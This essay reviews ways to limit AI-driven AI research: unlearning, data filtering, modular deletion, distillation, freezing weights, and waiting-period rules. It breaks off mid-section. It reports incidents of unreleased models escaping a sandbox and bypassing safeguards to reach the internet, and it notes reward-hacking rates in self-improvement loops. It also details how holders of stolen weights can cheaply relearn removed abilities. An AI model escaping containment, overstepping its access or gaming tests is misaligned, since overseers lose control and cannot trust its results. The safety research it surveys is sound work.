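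Two papers from 2026 report similar results. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* describes edits that stopped a model from revealing a memorised secret. Direct retraining brought the secret back within one to three steps, whichever part of the network the edit had changed. *Distance Is Not Enough* compares several unlearning methods and finds that the knowledge returned faster after some than others, but enough training restored it in every case. A developer who used unlearning to remove a model's ability to do AI research would most likely only hide that ability, and a thief with the weights could expect to restore it with little retraining.

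### Filtering the training data

A model can't bury knowledge that it never had, so other researchers remove the unwanted material before training starts. In the largest open test of this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models ignorant of the biology behind bioweapons:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject.
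2. A program searched every training document and flagged those with at least two of the terms.
3. In the strict version, the researchers threw out everything flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let the harmless ones back in.
4. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what was left.

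Filtering with the milder pipeline took less than 1% of the computation used in training. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test where they couldn't compare the answer choices side by side. O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing biology for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

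To see what this means for someone who holds the weights, compare the relearning tokens with the 550 billion tokens of the original training:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or about 0.055%

That is one token of fine-tuning for every 1,800 tokens of original training. Processing a token takes roughly as much computation in full fine-tuning as in pretraining, so the ratio of computation is about the same. The attacker starts with nearly everything the original training produced and can try to restore the missing abilities with less than a thousandth of the computation.

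However, the experiment stopped at 305 million tokens, and full recovery could take many more. Even a hundred times as many would be about 5.5% of pretraining, still far less than it would take to build an equally capable model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect finding good data to be harder. The dataset they used, along with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

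#### Finer filters

Filtering can also remove single tokens, so a page about vaccine-producing sweet potatoes might lose a few medical phrases and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about a thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology, which is close to medicine, but they detected no loss in more distant subjects.

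Relearning medicine took 13 times as many tokens after the best token filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method, but whole-document filtering took only 1.5 times as many as RMU. By this measure, a crude filter may be hardly better than unlearning. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining, after every method they tested. The share fell fastest for unlearning. If it keeps falling as models grow, the models people most want to restrict will also need the least compute to restore, relative to the compute used to train them.

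Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternate ordinary pretraining on filtered data with steps that make the model worse at text on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. At 1 billion weights, their model needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens as a model trained only on filtered data to catch up with an unfiltered model. Stronger suppression somewhat reduces performance on ordinary text, though the trade-off improved as the models got larger.

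#### The dispute over *Deep Ignorance*

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the models from *Deep Ignorance*. A network's weights can be rewritten in many ways without changing its answers, and Rosati and colleagues did this with little computation and no extra training or data. In short fine-tuning runs, the filtered model then learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered one. They could also reverse the original ranking by changing the unfiltered model so that it learned more slowly. They conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* came from the form of the weights, and that filtering may add little or nothing.

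I would be too quick to accept all of that, on this evidence, as a verdict on filtering.

Their runs lasted 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. On questions outside the fine-tuning data, the altered filtered model still scored somewhat below the unfiltered one. The result shows that measuring how much training one attack needs to restore an ability doesn't establish how much another attack would need, but it doesn't show that filtering fails against a long attack.

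Rosati and colleagues also give a small example showing that a completely absent ability can be easy to learn. Their model has a single weight, *a*, and outputs *a* × *x*, where *x* is either +1 or −1 and the correct answer is always *x*. At *a* = 0 the output is always 0, whatever the correct answer is. The loss is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes the model perfect. Learning took only one step because the model already had everything else it needed. A general system that lacked only the specialised part of AI research might be in a similar position, although nobody knows how small the missing part would be.

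### Confining knowledge and deleting it

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text, and some always slips through. Localisation lets the model read all of it but steers what it learns into a part of the network that the developer later deletes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a model of 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia:

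1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, training changed only the reserved weights.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
4. The remaining articles trained the whole network in the ordinary way.
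5. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The method works well even with bad labels because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the language to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and the rest of the network learned only about as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

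In the Wikipedia experiment, the damage to general knowledge was equivalent to training with about 5% less computation. Relearning biology to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million biology tokens, the same as after strict filtering. After RMU, it took 13 million.

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original training data, or roughly 137 million. The attacker therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained, compared with about a tenth after unlearning. By that standard, the knowledge was gone. But Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, because the models were very small and the experiment measured loss rather than performance on real tasks.

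Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the idea up in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a model a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module removed much of the model's advantage in that subject and left the others largely intact. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap on removed subjects widened with size, while the gap on retained ones stayed small. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, which they describe as a limited adversary, so it is weak evidence of how the method would hold up against a determined one.

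*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports larger experiments, on models with 8 billion weights for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning. The experiments put the unwanted behaviour into add-on parts attached to a finished model. This might help remove a skill learned late in training, but it wouldn't remove anything the model had already learned in pretraining.

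Localisation does little to stop a model's owner from using the localised ability. Roland and colleagues designed their modules so that a developer could keep them and switch them on for trusted users. A company that did this with AI research could give the public a restricted model and use the full one in its own laboratory, without any retraining to restore the ability.

### Distilling a cleaned model into a new one

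In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that when an ability is hidden in the teacher but not removed, distillation can produce a student that comes much closer to lacking it.

The researchers first trained one model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model, even on Korean text. Ordinary tests would have shown both models to be equally bad at Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A network that started with random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as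 slowly as the English-only model.

The developer therefore trains the original model to unlearn the ability, then uses that model as the teacher for a new network. The student learns to copy the teacher's behavior without inheriting the weights that still hold the old knowledge. Lee and colleagues also tried this with arithmetic, removing multiplication and division while trying to keep addition and subtraction. In some tests, the students relearned the removed abilities almost as slowly as models that had never seen the unwanted material.

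Training a whole new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβN

Here θ is the weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to destroy. The damaged network then learns from the unlearned one until it works again. With a higher α, relearning the removed ability is slower, but the repair takes more computation. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

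The results were less clear on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights. Relearning dangerous knowledge became harder, but the model's average score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant the student to learn. *Beyond Owls* (2026) demonstrates this effect, called *subliminal learning*, with learned capabilities. In some of its experiments, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which is close to what Lee and colleagues did. The paper presents the results as proof that such transfer can happen and does not estimate how often it would. A developer would still have to test how much training the student needs to relearn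 the old ability, rather than assume that distillation removed it.

The main experiments compare as follows:

| Method | Weights | What the researchers removed | Damage to other abilities | Relearning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (Deeb and Roger) | 8 billion | Facts from pretraining | Up to 5% of accuracy | 628 facts restored at least 88% of accuracy on other removed facts |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | None observed | Substantial resistance through 305 million tokens, now disputed |
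| Localisation (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Biology | Equivalent to about 5% of training computation | 92 million biology tokens |
| Distillation (Lee and colleagues) | 100 million; 2 billion | Korean and some arithmetic; dangerous knowledge | 4.88% lower on a broad test in the larger model | Close to a filtered model in the best small-model tests |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the methods, because the experiments used different models and stopped at different points. The direct comparisons are more useful, and unlearning alone performed worst in them.

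### From biology to AI research

No published study appears to have removed the ability to do AI R&D from a model and measured how hard it is to restore. The closest work removes much narrower skills than designing and running experiments. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ToolDelete as the first framework for making a model forget how to use a particular software tool. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tests ways to make models forget outdated programming commands while still writing good code. Existing methods had to trade forgetting against other coding ability.

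A developer would first have to decide what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents. Papers on training neural networks might fit that description, but debugging, statistics and experimental design appear throughout the training data. Rathi and Radford note that their filter targets text *about* medicine, whereas the ideal filter would target text that makes a model *better* at medicine. These two kinds of text overlap a lot for medicine but may overlap much less for AI research, where a physics textbook or a well-written database program could teach something useful.

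Removing everything that contributes to a model's skill at AI research would be worse. *Position* (2026), a paper on what "machine unlearning" should mean, observes that if some data helped to produce a broader ability, a model that truly loses the data's influence must also lose that part of the ability. Because AI research overlaps so much with other technical work, the realistic target is its specialised knowledge. Experiments on biology and medicine suggest that a developer could remove much of this knowledge from a model's weights.

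It is harder to say how long the ability would stay removed. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a shortage of good data would hold attackers back, and *Distance Is Not Enough* gives that hope some support, because fine-tuning on the forgotten examples restored far more than fine-tuning on indirect substitutes. But AI research is unusually open, with papers, textbooks and code free to download, so an attacker could easily assemble the missing material. For this reason alone, measurements of how hard it is to relearn weapons biology probably overstate the protection for AI research.

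A model might regain a removed ability without retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models could use it to answer questions about biology that had been left out of their training data. An additional safeguard, called circuit breaking, made this harder by disrupting the model's internal processing of the subject. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. Finding an answer in a passage is much easier than doing research, so the result doesn't mean that a filtered model with a search engine could do AI research. But reading papers is part of a researcher's job, and a system near human level would be much better than these models at learning from what it reads.

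Researchers would also find it hard to tell whether a removal had worked. The test that Deeb and Roger designed needs a set of facts where knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others, and they say that it can't easily cover a capability such as coding. Practice at one programming problem teaches something about the next. If a model improved at AI research after a little practice, the researchers wouldn't know whether they had uncovered an old skill or taught a new one, though someone who stole the model could use the skill either way.

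Restoring a removed ability is easiest for the model's owner. Rathi and Radford found that most of the gains from filtering come early. They infer that a developer could train the missing material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, though they think this would still be expensive for an outsider. Filtering might therefore delay someone who stole the model and had a small budget, but barely slow the company that did the filtering.

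Researchers could test much of this by repeating the medical experiments but filtering out machine-learning text instead of medical text, though they would need larger models. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. The same problem applies to AI research, since a model with 1.8 billion weights can't do much of it even when trained on all the data. To measure how much ability the filtering removes, researchers would need to pretrain one model that is good at AI research and another on the same data with the machine-learning text removed. Few organisations outside the leading AI companies can afford to do that at the scale required.

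## Experiments in which systems improve while their weights stay fixed

A developer who can't reliably remove a model's ability to do AI research might lock its weights instead, so that no further training can change it. This would stop the model from fine-tuning itself, but it could still improve by rewriting its scaffold, writing itself better tools, spending more computation on each question, or running many copies of itself at once. It could also improve the code and chips that its developer will use to train the next model.

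Many researchers who study self-improvement already work with fixed weights, because they can't afford to train a large model or can only reach one through a company's interface. Their experiments therefore show roughly what freezing the weights would and wouldn't prevent.

### Rewriting the scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own scaffold, takes its name from a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. They began with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files, and repeated these steps 80 times:

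1. The program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

On SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in real Python projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

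Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. It improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, so letting the improved agents do the editing helped. However, the starting agent was deliberately basic, and some of the improvement came from adding features that human engineers had already built elsewhere. The best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent of the time on SWE-bench and fell short of the best commercial ones.

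The finished scaffold also raised the scores of other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the SWE-bench run, scored 19% with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the finished one. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23% to 33%.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to AI research. In their system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent, which then works on tasks such as training a small model or improving another agent's prompts. The system keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best previous score on hidden data. Every version gets the same budget in dollars, so an agent can't win by spending more.

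In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which seven were kept. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years. Two other runs produced only two and four successful rewrites. The final agent matched or beat Weco's on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, a subject that was not used in selecting it.

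The original agent put its whole history into every prompt. The final one used a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. It also changed strategy when progress stalled. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which changes contributed most to the improvement. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking (raising the score without a matching real gain) fell from 55% to 32%, even though one might expect this sort of loop to produce agents that cheat on tests.

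### Tools, notes, longer thinking and more copies

A model that writes its own tools is a narrower version of the same idea. If it makes mistakes in long calculations, it can write a program to do them, and every later copy can use that program. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that write such programs, check them and keep the ones that work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Collecting tools only helps up to a point, because a large library fills with near-duplicates and the right tool becomes hard to find. Newer systems therefore merge and prune their libraries.

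Memory may matter more for the proposal to design out self-improvement, since it lets a model with fixed weights keep new knowledge. Liu and colleagues mention Épi, a research system that carries its notes from one session to the next without changing its weights. But a model that relies on notes has to look them up each time it needs them, and it can read only a limited amount at once.

A model can also reason for longer before it answers, or criticise and revise its answer. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues report that repeated self-revision stops helping after a few rounds. Without an outside check, it often makes the answer worse.

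With an outside check, the model can simply try many times. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If *n* attempts are independent, then:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The real figure is usually lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model's chance of success is zero, extra attempts achieve nothing. The system also needs a way to pick out the successful attempt. Liu and colleagues give the examples of AlphaCode and CodeT, which run candidate programs and use the results to choose between them. Choosing between research ideas is much harder when the only test is a long training run.

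Copies can also divide up the work. If one copy can run a useful experiment, ten thousand copies can run many, given enough compute. The laboratory then gets more research done even though no single copy becomes a better researcher.

### The gains expressed as training compute

A better prompt and a better tool are hard to compare when researchers test them on different tasks. Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It estimates the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the improvement a technique produces on a benchmark.

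Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. But the survey included techniques that involve some fine-tuning, which a freeze on the weights would rule out. The multiples also depend on the task, and multiplying them together could overstate the combined gain, because each technique may not add its full benefit on top of the others. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers already train current models to use tools and reason at length, so an outsider who adds a basic version of either would gain much less.

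### Improving the code and chips behind the next model

A model whose weights stay fixed can still help build a successor. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that does this with Gemini models. A fast model proposes many changes to a program, and a stronger one proposes fewer but better changes. Automatic tests then run and score each version, and the system puts promising versions into later prompts so the models can build on them.

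AlphaEvolve made one of the *kernels* used in training Gemini 23% faster. (A kernel is a small routine that carries out a heavy calculation, in this case multiplying large matrices.) This shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The two numbers imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time:

Time saved in the kernel = 1 − 1/1.23 ≈ 19%

Kernel's share of training time ≈ 1% ÷ 19% ≈ 5%

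Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time. If AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1% every round, it would take 69 rounds to halve it.

The system also sped up a version of FlashAttention, another important kernel, by as much as 32.5%, and its method of scheduling jobs recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It removed unnecessary parts from a circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Feedbagel's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of a later announcement, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache (its fast temporary storage), work that had previously taken people months.

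The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a simpler automated research loop in 2026. As Srikanth and colleagues describe it, the loop repeatedly edits one piece of code and keeps each edit that improves a validation score. Both approaches can improve AI software while the model that proposes the edits stays the same. Both need a score that a computer can calculate quickly, so they suit kernels and small training runs but are less useful for choosing a laboratory's research direction.

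### Where the gains level off

The clearest evidence of levelling off comes from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. They let six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, improve their own scaffolds over three rounds, with each model diagnosing its own failures and proposing its own changes. The mean score started at 80.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer.

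| Round | Mean gain in points | Mean score afterwards | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 87.3% | 37% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 90.1% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 91.3% | 12% |

Some slowdown was inevitable, since no model can score above 100%. The last column therefore shows each gain as a share of the remaining failures, and that share also shrank. The remaining tasks were probably the hardest, so the table can't show whether the improver got weaker or its job got harder. By the third round, the average model gained only about one task.

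Tan and colleagues explain the limit by saying that a closed loop amplifies the ability a model already has but doesn't add new ability. A better scaffold helps a model use what it already knows, for example by reminding it to check its work. Once the scaffold draws out most of that ability, further edits help little. Each added instruction also gives the model more to read on every run, and instructions can conflict. Liu and colleagues add that a revised scaffold helps only if the model can follow it.

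Smaller improvements are also harder to detect. In AIDE², a rewrite that gets a lucky score becomes the version that later rewrites must beat, and the search then builds on a change that may not have helped. Repeating each evaluation more times would reduce this problem but require more compute per round.

Under the amplifier argument, a frozen model with a good test can still discover things that weren't in its training data. A test result is information from outside the model, as Tan and colleagues recognise, and so is a document or a measurement. AlphaEvolve used test results to find a way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. The levelling off in the scaffold experiments is a narrower result, because it concerns only how much the model improved at a given set of tasks.

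These experiments also don't show that the wider loop must stop. Burtsev (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* to show how improvement could accelerate for a while, then slow as one approach to research runs out of easy gains. A new approach could make it accelerate again. This result is theoretical, but it is consistent with a loop that stalls until somebody supplies a better AI model.

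### Tests of the improver

An improver that never changes can still produce a series of better agents, so a rising score doesn't prove that a system has become better at improving itself. To test that, researchers have to give the old and new improvers the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare how much progress each makes. The agent's own score isn't enough, because a high-scoring agent doesn't always have the most productive descendants, as shown by results from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues cite.

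In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it could edit the procedure for proposing edits, part of which the original system kept fixed. The researchers first ran the new system on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the improver and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

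The improver that had practised on two other subjects raised the grading score by 0.630, while the original improver's median gain was zero. When the researchers transferred the improver without the agent that solved the tasks, the gain was still 0.620. The practised improver had developed methods that were useful in any subject, such as recording which changes worked and checking those records before making new ones. Improvers from the older Darwin Gödel Machine, customised for the same two practice subjects, produced no gain in grading.

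That is good evidence that an improver can get better with fixed weights, but the original improver was easy to beat. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. When Zhang and colleagues let the systems keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, the one with earlier practice reached 0.640 and the other reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Practice seems to have given the improver a head start without clearly raising the level it could reach. The rules for testing agents and choosing which ones to modify also stayed fixed in the main experiments.

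In a harder test, Srikanth and colleagues put the best agent from the first 50 steps of their run in charge of improving research agents and compared it with Weco's human-designed agent in the same job. Over three runs each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent approached its final level in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's, but three runs were too few to establish a real difference.

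Tan and colleagues got a more positive result with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. An updated improver added 7.2 points in the second round, compared with 4.9 for the original. By the fifth round the gains had fallen to 1.4 and 0.7 points. But this system could change its weights as well as its scaffold, so the experiment doesn't show what a frozen model would have achieved. They also accounted separately for the resources used to update the improver. In none of the experiments here did a frozen system's gains keep growing from one round to the next.

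### What a freeze achieves

Results from the same smaller model give a rough idea of how much a developer loses by freezing weights. Tan and colleagues gave several methods equal budgets and averaged the results over four tests. Editing only the scaffold added 6.6 points, training only the weights added 3.9, and a system that could create new training data, edit the scaffold and train the weights added 10.9. Freezing the weights therefore sacrificed at most 4.3 points in this experiment. The loss would probably be much larger in the long run, because the researchers used a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, whereas developers make their largest advances by training new models with far more.

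A model whose weights are frozen can no longer turn what it discovers into trained skill. It has to rely on notes, tools and instructions, which slows its improvement and seems to make the gains run out sooner. Anyone who can pay for the compute can still let the model reason for longer or run more copies of it. The freeze is also only a rule or a lock, and someone with a copy of the weights can get around it by fine-tuning them.

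A freeze on a system's weights is least effective at preventing work on a successor. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training without retraining the models that proposed the new code, so a freeze would have allowed it. A better scaffold can also be transferred from one model to another, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's was.

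## Rules that limit the use of AI to build better AI

Freezing a model's weights doesn't stop anyone from using the model to design the next one. A rule can forbid that use, but the model keeps the ability, so the rule's effect depends on who follows it and who checks. In 2026, AI companies, scientists and governments proposed many such rules, and a few companies began trying them out internally.

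### A threshold for precautions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. Anthropic crosses the policy's AI R&D threshold when AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate and AI is plausibly the reason. Under the 2025 version, which used the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, a model at this level needed security that could keep state-backed thieves from copying its weights. Anthropic also expected to have to explain how it was controlling the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

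Crossing this threshold triggers precautions, but a company that meets the requirements can go on using AI to build AI as fast as it likes. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and it has rewritten the policy several times. The trigger also comes late, because a doubling shows up only after a period of faster progress, and somebody then has to work out how much of the increase came from AI rather than from extra chips or staff.

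### Delays and waiting periods

In its June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic discussed a coordinated slowdown among developers, since pausing alone mostly changes which company leads. By the autumn, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the slowdown to start sooner. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with a plan for legislation and some steps that Anthropic was already taking. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable.

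One step Anthropic took was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic decides when the delay ends. A commenter on that post asked how anyone could tell a real pause from the ordinary work cycle, since the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would expose a fake. That gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against a company that schedules a real delay for when it would least disrupt its work.

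The other step is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, and Amodei describes the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's researchers can also keep using the previous model for any purpose.

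OpenAI has slowed its training too, but in response to incidents with its own models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay in training OpenAI's most powerful models to September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

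#### Turning the wait into a law

Amodei wants a longer wait for every frontier AI company. A law has to draw a line somewhere between the routine help that AI already gives its developers and a model that builds its own successor unaided, and he suggests doing this with a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the period substantially.

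His plan would also require each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who would verify that its risk controls work as described. Anthropic has begun working with some. Under the plan, the government could block internal training and use, as well as public releases, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, worked out how such a wait might run in practice:

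1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*.
2. It sends an auditor a *hash* of each checkpoint that it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so changing the weights changes the fingerprint.
3. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
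4. After that, it may use the checkpoint internally for other work.

The developer could keep training the same weights during the wait. Annawang considered blocking that too, but thought that developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing and that better methods would accumulate in the meantime. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

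Under annawang's proposal, a developer must compare each new checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements eventually add up to a large one. A rule that compared each model only with the one before it would tempt developers to split a large improvement into many small ones.

### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay in December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The number comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, with one pretraining run starting six weeks late and all other research continuing. So roughly 6% of the delay survives:

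2.5 days ÷ 42 days ≈ 0.06

The pause stops only one activity. Researchers continue their experiments, and the run that starts in January can use what they have learned. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The simulated delay depends on assumptions about how quickly research speeds up further research, which nobody knows precisely.

The estimate also covers only part of the delay's purpose. If six weeks of security work keeps a thief from copying the next model, that may matter more than two or three days on the calendar. If the simulation is about right, the delay barely slows research, so it probably reduces Anthropic's research lead very little. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

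A recurring wait does more, because it applies to one model after another. Lifland estimated the effect on two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model for superintelligence:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
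|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions. For these figures, Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The columns agree, but this isn't independent confirmation because they all rest on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

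The total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day offer and assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six full waits would total 84 days, more than twice the delay Gould and Bostock found. They attribute the difference to research continuing during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

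A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose a new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one did, and the company has to wait *w* days before using it. The company still gets *w*/*g* days' worth of new-model research done with the old model, so the loss is:

Research time lost = *w* × (1 − 1/*g*)

With a wait of 14 days, the company loses about 4.7 days if *g* = 1.5 and about 1.3 days if *g* = 1.1. A wait therefore causes the most delay when each model is a big advance on the last. The totals in the table exceed a single wait because later generations also start late, an effect the formula leaves out.

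Amodei suggested in his September essay that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time. By their figures, a 60-day wait would add about four months. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI R&D.

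### Limits on the models that come out

OpenAI's leaders have suggested restricting the result of the research. On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz reports. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a way to measure it. Developers would commit to common limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

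Perplexity = e^loss

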